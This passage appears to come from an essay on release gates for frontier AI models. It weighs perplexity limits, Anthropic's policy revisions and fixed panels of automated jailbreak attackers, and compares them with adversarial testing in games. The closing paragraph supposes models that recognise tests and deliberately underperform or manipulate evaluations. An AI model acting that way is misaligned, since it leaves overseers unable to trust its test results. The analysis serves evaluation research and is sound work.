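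A later proposal would avoid opponents almost entirely. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's leaders want common capability limits for the whole industry. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross one. They suggest basing the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the correct pieces the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

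exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_k).

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

Perplexity doesn't depend on the choice of opponent, but it has other weaknesses as a release gate. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable through better reasoning without crossing the limit. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't check the values because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

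### For and against a fixed panel of attackers

A fixed panel would make results easier to compare. OpenAI warns that readers generally can't compare scores between older and newer system cards, because the graders, test questions and policies change. If every developer ran the same attackers with the same settings and number of attempts, a change in the score would have fewer possible explanations. An outside auditor could also repeat the test, as anyone can with the public Pgx checkpoints in board games.

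The second argument is that a panel is harder to renegotiate than a standard such as "adequate safeguards", and the history of Anthropic's policy shows why this matters. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company at first promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers pause and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It issued four more versions of the policy by July.

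A fixed panel would have made these changes easier to see but would not have prevented them, because a company that writes its own rules can change a numerical limit as easily as a sentence. A gate is hard to renegotiate only if someone other than the developer controls it. Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged each developer's safety arguments.

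The main argument against a fixed panel is that developers can train against it. OpenAI already trains its models against automated attackers, which is a reasonable way to improve the models but makes those attackers less useful as a test. Even without cheating, developers gradually fit a model to the panel if they keep the training changes that improve its panel score. An outside body could keep the attacks secret, but each test reveals something about them, and a developer that runs the attacks on its own computers can record them.

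Panels also go out of date quickly. OpenAI has dropped two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in them. For a similar reason, it replaced some of its standard safety tests with examples that its existing models had handled badly. The new examples distinguish between models better, but they prevent the comparison with earlier results that a fixed panel was meant to allow.

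The most serious limit of a fixed panel is that it can't represent attackers who don't yet exist. In Go, each defence that researchers tried worked against known adversaries and failed against newly trained ones. OpenAI checks that old jailbreaks no longer work and also runs new rounds with its latest automated attackers. If a framework required only the first test, a model could pass while still being vulnerable to new attacks.

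A fixed panel is therefore useful as a minimum requirement. It can show that a new model hasn't lost protection that an older one had. Failing it is a good reason to delay a release, but passing it is a weak reason to go ahead. A stricter framework would also have to require new attackers and specify their access, their budget and who trains them. The published frameworks contain parts of such a rule, such as Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty participants, but not a complete one.

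### Where language models differ from game policies

The lessons from games about sample sizes and choosing the best checkpoint are statistical, so they apply directly to language models. Other parts of the comparison are only analogies.

A jailbreak test needs a person or another model to judge whether an answer gave harmful help, whereas the rules of Go or poker determine who has won. Changing the judge can change the score even if the attacker and the answers stay the same. Exploitability also can't be measured against optimal behavior, because no one can calculate the best possible result for a model that should help most users and refuse a few. A model that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test, so OpenAI reports unnecessary refusals alongside unsafe answers.

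The system under test is also harder to define for a language model than for a frozen game policy with fixed search settings, which stays the same in every match. A language model may behave differently with other instructions, more time to reason or new tools, and its developer may change all of these after release. A pass or fail result for one configuration may therefore not apply to another with the same weights.

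Researchers can train a small game policy ten times to find out how often the training method fails. Training a frontier model costs far too much to repeat like this, so the developer usually has only one model to judge. A pass therefore applies to that model and not to the training method.

The rock-heavy policy plays rock 60% of the time whether or not it is being tested, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance in evaluations as a research topic, and Anthropic expects that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If a model can recognise a test, its good results against any panel, fixed or new, are evidence about its behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way there.
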